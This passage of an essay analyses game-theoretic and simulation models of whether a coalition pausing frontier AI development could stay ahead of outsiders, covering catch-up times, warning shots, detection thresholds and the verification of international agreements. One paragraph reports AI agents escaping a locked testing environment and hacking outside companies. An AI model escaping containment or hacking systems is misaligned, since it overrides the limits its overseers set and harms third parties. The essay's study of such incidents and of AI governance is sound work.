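- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and slowing down are both equilibria.
- Above 1, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The danger depends on the more advanced firm's capability, so it doesn't cancel out of the leader's decision. When the leader pauses, the risk falls immediately, and its rival needs time to catch up. The leader also earns profits throughout instead of competing for a single prize, so it has more to lose from an early disaster and less to lose from a temporary slowdown. This favors a coalition with a lead, but only while the lead lasts. Once an outsider overtakes a halted coalition, the outsider's capability determines the risk, and the coalition's restraint no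 longer reduces it.

### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of a global catastrophe, wouldn't slow the race by itself, though many people expect governments to act after one. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals. Such an accident would raise states' estimates of D, which has no effect on when they deploy, and it could even speed up states that believe they are safer than their rivals. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable.

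That prediction is too strong if the outsider might not arrive. In the worked example, an accident that raised the coalition's estimate of K from 5 to 20 would raise the highest acceptable q from 46% to 81%. An accident could also lower the coalition's estimate of safety, s. If s fell from 0.85 to 0.5 while K stayed at 5, the highest acceptable q would rise to 87%, partly because a race that is likely to end in disaster is less worth winning. Even in Tan's model, the same change in s raises the prize needed to trigger deployment from 1.2 to 2.

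*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives other reasons to doubt warning shots. It argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from. A survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people might not connect it with superintelligence.

Nuclear accidents have only sometimes led to international agreements. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to American reforms but no treaty. After Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed borders, states agreed on two conventions within five months, helped by an international agency that already had the experts to draft them. But the conventions covered warning and assistance, and did not require any state to stop building reactors.

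A more direct test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. But they also said competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

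This suggests that accidents have some effect. It fits the claim that fear of a catastrophe increases support for joint restraint without making it attractive to stop alone. Besides the incident, Axios credits a series of earlier disclosures and rapid gains in capability.

The official response came on 29 September, when six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls and independent audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development. In Gan's model, audits like these could reduce the danger by increasing safety work, but each laboratory would still gain as much as before by going faster.

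## How long a halted coalition stays ahead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lowers everyone's risk until its rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines a simulation of two AI programmes with a game about whether states would keep an agreement to pause. The simulation estimates how many months a coalition could halt before an outsider overtook it, and the risk of catastrophe in the meantime.

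### The leader and the follower

The simulation starts with one developer working at full speed. The developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its capability ranges from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists), as in Gan's model of three laboratories.

A developer's speed depends partly on how much compute it uses for research. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months but that returns diminish, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. AI also helps with the research, making the same compute ten times as productive at level 1 as at level 0. The climb takes 18 months, with the second half of the scale covered in the last three.

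The chance of a catastrophe in any month is roughly

(danger of running the current system + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the developer's stock of safety knowledge. The danger from training is proportional to speed, so it stops during a pause, while safety knowledge keeps growing and protects every later system. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at each later level by 64%. Gan again sets the risk at full speed to 75%, here for a lone developer, and puts three-quarters of that danger in the last three months.

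The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month. The rest comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader through copied algorithms, stolen models or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Diffusion closes a fraction d of the capability gap, G, each month, so

follower's speed = a + dG

The follower has less to copy as it gets closer. It also builds up safety knowledge at only half the leader's usual rate.

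### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

Suppose the leader stops. When the remaining gap is g, the follower needs ε/(a + dg) months to close a small slice of it of width ε. Adding up the slices from G down to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed at that point, or G/(a + dG). Catching up would take the same time if the follower held that speed, but it takes longer because the follower slows as diffusion fades.

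For example, suppose diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month and the follower's own research closes a further 3.4% of the original gap. At first the follower closes 16.7% of the original gap a month, and at that rate it would catch up in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so after six months 31% of the gap is left and the follower's progress has slowed by more than half. Closing the rest takes another six months, and by the end only the follower's own research is closing the gap.

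Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating American companies. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan then calculates that, for both figures to hold in the full simulation, diffusion has to close 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

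The 81% is calculated from the one-year estimate, not measured, so it can't confirm that estimate. But it makes the estimate easier to question, because anyone who thinks that China would need a year to make up a six-month lead has to believe that about four-fifths of its progress is copied. In the simple formula, the share would have to be 94% if the raw lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

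At the same capability and date, the follower implied by this calculation does its own research at 13% of the leader's full speed, a rate the leader could match with 1.7% of its research compute. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than six, because compute has grown since the leader covered the same ground.

### Slowing down without being overtaken

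If the leader slows to a steady speed v instead of stopping, the gap drifts towards (v − a)/d. If v is at least as large as a, the gap never reaches zero, however much the follower copies, because copying can only bring the follower level with the leader. If v is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes. A halt means v = 0, so any outsider that does some research of its own will overtake a halted coalition if the halt and the research both last long enough.

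The leader needs to spend only about 0.86% of its total compute on research to avoid being overtaken. It has to match a follower whose research runs at 13.1% of its full speed. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, this takes 0.131², or 1.7%, of the compute the leader normally spends on research, which is half of its total. If the leader spends 0.5% of its total compute on research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

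This minimum level of frontier research is low, but it only keeps the coalition ahead, however narrowly. A leader just above the minimum takes 47 months to reach level 1, with the follower right behind it, which leaves no time to respond to anything. A coalition doing even this much frontier research would also have slowed down rather than halted.

A leader that halts can be overtaken and still reach level 1 first. Suppose it waits three years while the follower advances. The follower overtakes it after 12 months, but then progresses very slowly because it has nobody to copy. By the time the leader restarts, its compute has grown 64-fold, so it covers the whole scale in 3.6 months and reaches level 1 in month 39.6, ahead of the follower. Such rapid progress is itself dangerous. The AI Futures Project likewise warns that compute that builds up unused during an international pause could cause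 a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

If the coalition never restarted, the same equations with Gan's inputs would put the follower at level 1 in about month 48. The leader in a race would get there in month 18, so the halt would delay superhuman AI by two and a half years even though the outsider never slowed down. If the follower had instead kept pace entirely by its own research, it would reach level 1 in month 24, and the delay would be only six months. The delay a coalition can achieve alone therefore depends mostly on how much the outsider has been copying.

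### A pause, a brake and the risk of catastrophe

The table shows Gan's simulated chance of a global catastrophe when the follower races throughout. In the first three columns of figures, all danger is assumed to end for both sides as soon as either reaches level 1. In the last column, each programme is assumed to stay dangerous until it reaches level 1 itself. The small discrepancies are due to rounding.

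| Leader's policy | Total | From leader | From follower | Total if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older models may assist research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
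| 5% research and 25% safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 0.85% research and 25% safety throughout | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |

A 12-month pause cuts the risk from 80% to 29% if the leader spends it on safety, but only to 71% if the leader spends it serving customers. Moving research compute to safety raises safety's share from 5% to 55%, which makes safety knowledge grow a little over twice as fast. By the end of the year, the danger at each later level has fallen by almost 90%. The leader loses some of this gain after restarting, because it has four times as much compute and reaches the final level in about 11 months instead of 18.

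The leader can pause for at most twelve months before the follower overtakes it, so the 29% figure assumes that the leader restarts just as the follower draws level. A real coalition would have to restart earlier or know the outsider's progress very precisely.

If the follower paused for the same 12 months, the risk would be 27%, hardly lower than when the leader pauses alone. The main benefit of including the follower is that the pause can last longer. If both paused for two years, the risk would fall to 7%.

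A risk ceiling on only the leader can make the world less safe. Under this rule, the leader slows just enough to keep the danger it creates each month below a limit, and moves the freed compute into safety. The ceiling lowers the risk from 75% to 65% if there is no follower, but raises it from 80% to 97% if a follower is racing.

This happens because the ceiling does little early on, when the danger is low, and then holds the leader back near the top of the capability scale. The follower keeps copying a very capable leader and nearly catches up in capability, but with much less safety knowledge. Two dangerous programmes then run side by side for longer. The risk from the leader falls from 67% to 49%, but the risk from the follower rises from 13% to 47%. Requiring the leader to use only older models in its research has a similar effect. A fixed research share does better because it spreads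 the delay over the whole rise in capability.

This conflicts with the view of the AI Futures Project, which recommends a risk ceiling as its ideal policy partly because it slows development late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety. However, the project would loosen the ceiling if China sped up, and Gan's ceiling has no such provision. The project also concedes that spending more time at lower levels might be better if rivals could easily steal or distil the leader's models. Rivals can do so in Gan's baseline, where four-fifths of the follower's initial progress is copied.

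This is an argument for a halting coalition to stop early, because outsiders can't copy a system that the coalition never built. In Gan's baseline, the best time for the leader to pause is at the beginning. If the full-speed climb takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time is month 14.8, and the pause leaves a 49% risk, compared with 87% in a race. A slower takeoff therefore makes a pause by the leader alone less valuable, because a year is a smaller part of the climb.

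### If the first arrival doesn't end the danger

Most of the pause's apparent benefit depends on what happens when someone reaches level 1. In the baseline, the first arrival ends the danger from both programmes, for instance because the winner uses its AI to stop the loser's project. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that this is an assumption. Roussel et al. and Armstrong et al. make a similar assumption, that the loser's AI never runs.

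If both programmes run to completion, the race ends in catastrophe 99% of the time without a pause and 94% of the time with a 12-month pause, so the pause now removes five percentage points of risk instead of 51. It still makes the leader's programme much safer, but the follower continues and reaches the most dangerous levels with half as much safety research.

The ranking of policies also depends on whether danger ends at the first arrival. If it does, a 5% research share is much better than 0.85%, because the leader finishes sooner and ends the follower's risk. If the follower's risk continues, the 0.85% share is better, with a risk of 67% rather than 86%. A slower leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower takes longer and learns more about safety along the way.

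In the extreme case, where the coalition stops for good and the follower goes on alone, I estimate from Gan's inputs that the chance of catastrophe is a little over 60%.

That figure is rough, and the outsider would also be the only one with a superhuman AI. But the figure is lower than any in the last column of the table, so the case for staying in the race is weaker than it looks if reaching superhuman AI first doesn't make the world safe.

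This matters more for a halting coalition than for Gan's leader. To end the danger by building superintelligence first, the coalition would have to resume the work it stopped, keep control of the resulting system, and use it to shut down someone else's programme. A coalition that halted because it doubted anyone could control superintelligence can hardly count on being able to do this.

Improving the follower's safety greatly reduces the risk in this case. If the follower did as much safety research as the leader normally does, the risk after a 12-month pause would drop from 94% to 62%. If it kept its own weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47%. These reductions are probably too large, because the simulated follower can't respond by speeding up, as racers do in Stafford and colleagues' model.

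### Lengthening the catch-up time

A coalition can try to slow the outsider's own research, for example by restricting the outsider's supply of chips. It can also reduce diffusion by guarding its models and algorithms. According to the formula, cutting the outsider's own research by 1% adds 1% of the raw lead to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead.

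With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, cutting diffusion and cutting outside developers' own research are equally useful, and a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Cutting diffusion would be worth twice as much as cutting research if the raw lead were four months, and half as much if it were eight.

In the full simulation, cutting the follower's own speed by 25% lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months, and halving diffusion to 14.9. If the leader uses all the extra time to pause, the risk falls from 29% to 24% in the first two cases and to 18% in the third. Security, which reduces diffusion, looks like the better measure here, but the simulation compares a 50% cut in diffusion with a 25% cut in the follower's own speed. In the simple formula, halving either one lengthens the catch-up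 time to just over 16 months. The simulation also leaves out what each measure would cost.

Security may have more room for improvement. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, so racing ahead could just give China the results. It suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead later.

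### What the measurements suggest

The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is −ln(1 − x)/x, where x is the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The table gives the catch-up time in months.

| Raw lead | No diffusion | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| 6 months | 6.0 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
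| 7 months | 7.0 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.9 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is slightly longer than the lag Gan assumes and would lengthen the catch-up time to about 14 months at an 80% share.

Figures for 2026 point to a shorter lead. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the frontier on average since January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. When Kimi's developer released the weights in November, the lag was 64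 days. A three-month lead would halve Gan's catch-up time to about six months.

However, public scores probably understate the lead, so catching up would probably take longer than they suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public test data and eight to ten months on those with private data. The leading companies also hold back some of their best systems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has charted the performance of three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released. Followers may have unreleased models too, but they can't distil the leaders' unreleased models because they can't query them.

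A month of lead may also represent a wider capability gap than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text after the first stage of training, and finds that their prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. If capability has sped up in a similar way, a follower that has kept up by copying would take longer to catch up after a halt, because its own research would have to close a wider gap. The catch-up time would not lengthen if the follower's own research had sped up just as much.

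Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, which looks reasonable for the leaders. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that rate for Anthropic's spending and a threefold rate for OpenAI's. But during a halt, how long an outsider takes to catch up depends on the outsider's own compute. If it grows more slowly than Gan assumes, the coalition stays ahead longer. Because compute keeps growing during the halt, an outsider that starts later catches up faster, which limits how long an agreement can last in Gan's game.

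The level of the outsider's compute may be a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal skill in using it would do its own research at about 32% of the leader's speed, compared with Gan's 13%. In Gan's simulations, a follower six months behind catches up in 9.1 months if its own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months at 42%. Each Chinese company alone has less compute than the two combined, but a government could pool the resources of several larger companies, which would shorten the catch-up time further.

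Evidence on the role of algorithms is harder to interpret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms with a large part of the recent growth in capability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Algorithms are easier to copy than data centres, so this evidence is consistent with a high diffusion share. With a high diffusion share, outside developers take longer to close a given raw lead once the leader stops supplying new ideas.

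But training that needs little compute also helps an outsider with few chips, which shortens the coalition's lead. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, calls the compute figure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than expected. A reply points out that the figure covers most of the year's models and that the strongest may have used more compute.

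Better data could also shorten the catch-up time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. An outsider could go on using and improving public data after a halt, so if the same result holds at the frontier, more of its progress would continue without a leader to copy.

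Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which is close to other estimates. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.5. The lower exponent slightly shortens catch-up time because having a tenth of the leader's compute is less of a handicap, but it also slightly lengthens it because growth in compute speeds up the outsider's research less.

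METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research speed-up to AI. Tadepalli disputes this too, putting the share below 50% after allowing for the extra compute. If METR's estimate is closer to the truth, an outsider would accelerate more as it neared the frontier and would catch up sooner.

### When China is inside the coalition

Nearly all of these measurements compare American companies with Chinese ones or with open-weight models, so they apply to a coalition that China has not joined. If both countries halted, the outsiders would be weaker developers. Their initial gap might still be fairly small, because they could start from the best open-weight model already available, but they would lack the ability to advance beyond it on their own.

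In the worked example with a 12-month catch-up time, suppose the outsider starts with half the gap but has only a tenth of the follower's own research speed. It closes most of the gap quickly by copying, then gains much more slowly, and draws level after about 23 months. The inputs are arbitrary, but the result is close to the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect a pact between the United States and China to last without global enforcement.

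Several outsiders could catch up faster than one. Gan's model has a single follower, so applying it to a group requires an assumption about whether its members share their work. If they don't, the catch-up time depends only on the fastest member. If three outsiders, each as capable as the follower in the original example, pooled their research without duplicating any of it, their combined speed would triple and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to just over six.

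## Detection: how likely discovery must be for restraint to pay

A long catch-up time protects a coalition only if the coalition notices that somebody is catching up. This is hardest to notice when a member has signed the agreement but continues development in secret. A member tempted to do this has to weigh what it would gain if undetected against the chance that its partners will find out while they can still respond.

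### The detection threshold

If a member halts along with its partners, it gets J. If it races in secret and they find out within the response window, they restart their own development and it gets R. If they don't find out in time, it gets B. With a detection probability of D, cheating is worth (1 − D)B + DR on average, so halting is at least as good when

D ≥ (B − J) / (B − R)

A member that cheats successfully gains B − J over an honest member, and one that is discovered ends up B − R worse off than if it had succeeded. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, borrows an equivalent rule from cryptography, in which cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from discovery exceeds the gain.

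In *Agreements Have a Clock*, each of two countries values its own survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. They share control equally if both halt or both race, but if only one races, it gets all of it. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and waiting lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt (J) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
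| It alone races (B) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It alone halts (E) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Gan chose these numbers for illustration. They make the game a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. With monitoring, a joint halt can hold if D is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The threshold is low because cheating gains a country only 0.7, while discovery costs it 2.2. But at that threshold, a member that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so the coalition is relying on every member to make the same calculation and decide not to cheat. Deterring a member that valued control at 6 instead of 4 would take a 44% chance of discovery, and its partners might not know that until too late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims higher, for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear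 material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

### What members will pay for

Gan turns the threshold into a game about whether two countries would sign an agreement in the first place.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat. If the follower refuses, both race.
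2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring.
3. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.
4. If only one advances and monitoring exposes it within the response window, the other decides whether to restart.

The chance of at least one discovery in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (B − R)/(J − R). With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, monitoring would take 31 months on average to expose a cheat. Monitoring at this level reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

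A joint halt is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring, which also limits m to at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. With a 12-month window, that gives at most a 49% chance of discovery. Matching the IAEA's 90% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. It would be worth paying for only if monitoring cost less than a third as much.

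Together, the two limits mean the window must be at least 6.9 months. If it is shorter, the burden of deterring a cheat is greater than the members' gain from stopping.

The threat to restart must also be credible, meaning that a country that discovers a cheat must prefer joining the race (R) to remaining exposed (E). In the example, restarting recovers control worth 1.2 on average, minus 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for extra danger, so the country restarts. But if a race between the two carried more than a 53% risk of catastrophe, the country would do better to keep waiting. The cheat would know this, so the risk of discovery would not deter it.

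This is a problem for a coalition that halted because it thinks a race would probably end in disaster. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those from the simulation, in which a race carries an 80% risk, no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to race in response to cheating becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but a halt is worth so little extra that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once. A coalition that is very afraid of a race therefore needs some other way to respond to cheating.

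Even when an agreement meets all these conditions, mutual racing is still an equilibrium, as in any assurance game.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear arms treaty that distinguished between gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's response window has to be long enough for all three. When a follower cheats, the window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader takes to restart.

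During a pause, neither side's capability changes, so the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in the baseline, so a secret project that starts later closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
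| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The required chance of discovery is 32% in every row, but inspectors have less time to achieve it as the pause goes on. The agreement can hold until month 18.9 at the latest, when the window for discovery falls to 6.9 months. By month 24, the monitoring needed would leave each country worse off than a race. Under a fixed standard of detection, inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

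| Change from the baseline | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The planned pause in this example is 36 months. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement holds until month 31.8, after which a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends. In the last row, the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, which cuts the risk of a joint pause by about a third. J rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and the countries can sustain more monitoring. The pause in Plan A would last five years, which extends past every date in the table.

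These dates assume that compute keeps growing and that a follower gains something decisive by overtaking a leader that has paused. A treaty might change the first assumption by also freezing the countries' stocks of AI chips. The window would then stop shrinking in this model, though better algorithms could still shorten it. The second assumption might be wrong, because in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches superhuman AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

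### Members that start level

A coalition of near equals has less time, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement with such a follower can't begin. At half that cost it can, because the window then needs to be only 3.4 months, but by my calculation the agreement would last about five months.

If two countries are level, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so the window is zero. Gan therefore asks how big a lead the cheat would need before the other country could no longer recover. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost. If the cheat needed nine months, an agreement could last until month 5.7, and if it needed 12 months, until month 12.4.

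An unequal division of control makes things worse for whoever gets less. If the leader would take 60% of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating, and the agreement ends in month 2.9.

### When monitoring reassures

If the lone racer's risk of catastrophe rises from the 20% assumed so far to 34%, B falls to 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as J. Above 34%, no country would cheat even if it were sure to go undetected, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

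At a 40% risk, monitoring is still useful, but mainly because it reassures honest members that they aren't being naive. B is 2.2 and E is 0.4, so by the confidence formula a country would halt only if it were at least 67% sure that the other would halt too. Now suppose each has a 50% chance of discovering a secret advance in time. A country that halts while the other cheats can then restart half the time, which raises E to 0.7. The average payoff to a lone racer, B, falls to 1.6. The confidence needed to halt drops to 25%.

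A real coalition would probably include some members that think superintelligence is uncontrollable and need reassurance, and others that think they could control it and need to be deterred. For the whole coalition to hold, the chance of detection must be high enough to deter the member most tempted to defect.

### The first defector's chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, approach the problem from the other end. The guarantees would come from a security processor inside each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had been doing or refuse to do prohibited work. Their model asks how likely the first country to defect would be to win the race that followed. They set the value of a joint halt at 1 and treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, with a value of 0. An agreement is then stable if

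value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10% risk, the defector's chance of winning must be below 74%. Above a risk of one third, the agreement is stable whatever that chance is. (Their text gives this second threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 minus that figure.)

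Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to keep the defector's chance of winning close to 50%. To compare this with Gan's threshold, suppose a defector has an even chance if its rival finds out in time and is certain to win otherwise. The 74% limit then requires a detection probability of 52%. If winning were worth 2, the requirement would rise to 89%. So the low 32% in Gan's example depends a good deal on the payoffs, and a state that cared more about winning would need much closer watching.

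The assumption about losing also makes agreements look more stable than they are. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most states would rather lose to other humans than to an AI, so the formula overstates how bad racing would be for them.

Chips that only report what they are doing would expose cheating quickly, but if the agreement collapsed, every country would have a large amount of unrestricted compute and the race could be very fast. Chips that block prohibited work would prevent most cheating, but a country that found a flaw in them could race while its rivals' chips were still locked, which would raise its chance of winning.

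### Inspectors who can't look everywhere

In Gan's game, the countries pay for a fixed level of monitoring in advance, but inspectors often have to decide from week to week whether a visit is worth making. Gan cites work by Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues on inspection games, which model such choices.

In the simplest version, both sides choose at random in equilibrium. If inspectors always visited, the member would never cheat and the visits would be a waste of money, but if they never visited, the member would cheat. With Gan's payoffs and visits that always expose cheating, inspectors visit 32% of the time, which leaves the member indifferent between cheating and complying. The member cheats just often enough to make visits worthwhile, which is 25% of the time if a visit costs 0.1 and discovering a cheat is worth 0.4 to the inspectors' side (R − E).

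If cheating becomes more tempting, inspectors visit more often but the member cheats at the same rate, because that rate depends only on the cost of a visit and the value of discovery to the inspectors' side. If inspectors instead commit in advance to visiting slightly more than 32% of the time, the member does best never to cheat. This is a reason to fix the inspection rate in the treaty and fund inspections years ahead. After a few years without a violation, members will be tempted to cut the budget, even though the inspections may be why there were no violations.

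### False alarms

In Gan's game, monitoring never accuses an honest member. Real monitoring sometimes would, which weakens deterrence because complying no longer guarantees J. If an honest member has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that ends the agreement, the detection probability needed to make restraint worthwhile rises from 32% to 39%.

The effect on the accuser is worse. Suppose the coalition thinks there is a 5% chance that a member is cheating. Monitoring exposes 32% of cheats and falsely accuses 10% of honest members. After an alarm, the chance that the member is cheating is only 14%. Restarting leaves the coalition 0.4 better off if the member is cheating and 1.5 worse off if the member is honest, because the coalition and the member then end up in a race. The coalition should therefore restart only if it is at least 79% sure that the member is cheating. It would ignore the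 alarm, and a member that knew this could cheat without much fear.

A single alarm would justify restarting only if the rate of false alarms were below 0.5%. It is more practical to treat an alarm as grounds for a closer look. If the treaty lets inspectors visit a suspect site at short notice, an honest member can clear itself quickly, and a refusal is itself evidence of a violation. But those visits use up part of the response window.

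### When inspection is itself a threat

A more basic objection is that states may refuse the monitoring they need. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Closer monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but it also reveals information that would help the monitoring state in a war. An agreement has to be transparent enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or arm itself, than keep the deal.

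Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even if detection was imperfect. When inspections reveal more, deterring cheating may require more monitoring than is safe to accept, in which case no agreement works.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use inspections to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore reassured no one, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, partly because spies could count them without inspections.

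Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources. If being inspected also harmed each country's security by the same amount, this would be equivalent to doubling that cost, and the agreement in the example could never begin.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that detection is especially hard for AI because its civilian and military uses look almost identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to algorithms, training data and military systems. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an IAEA for AI would not work.

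This is a strong argument against rules about what AI may be used for, but a halt is easier to check. It covers both civilian and military development, so inspectors mainly have to find out whether anyone is training a frontier model. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction between banning the production of nuclear material, which takes place at a few large plants, and banning its use in weapons, which could happen at many military bases. Frontier training resembles the production of nuclear material as long as it needs large clusters.

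The problem remains, though, because armies and intelligence agencies would still run existing AI on the same kinds of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could show compliance without exposing any secrets.

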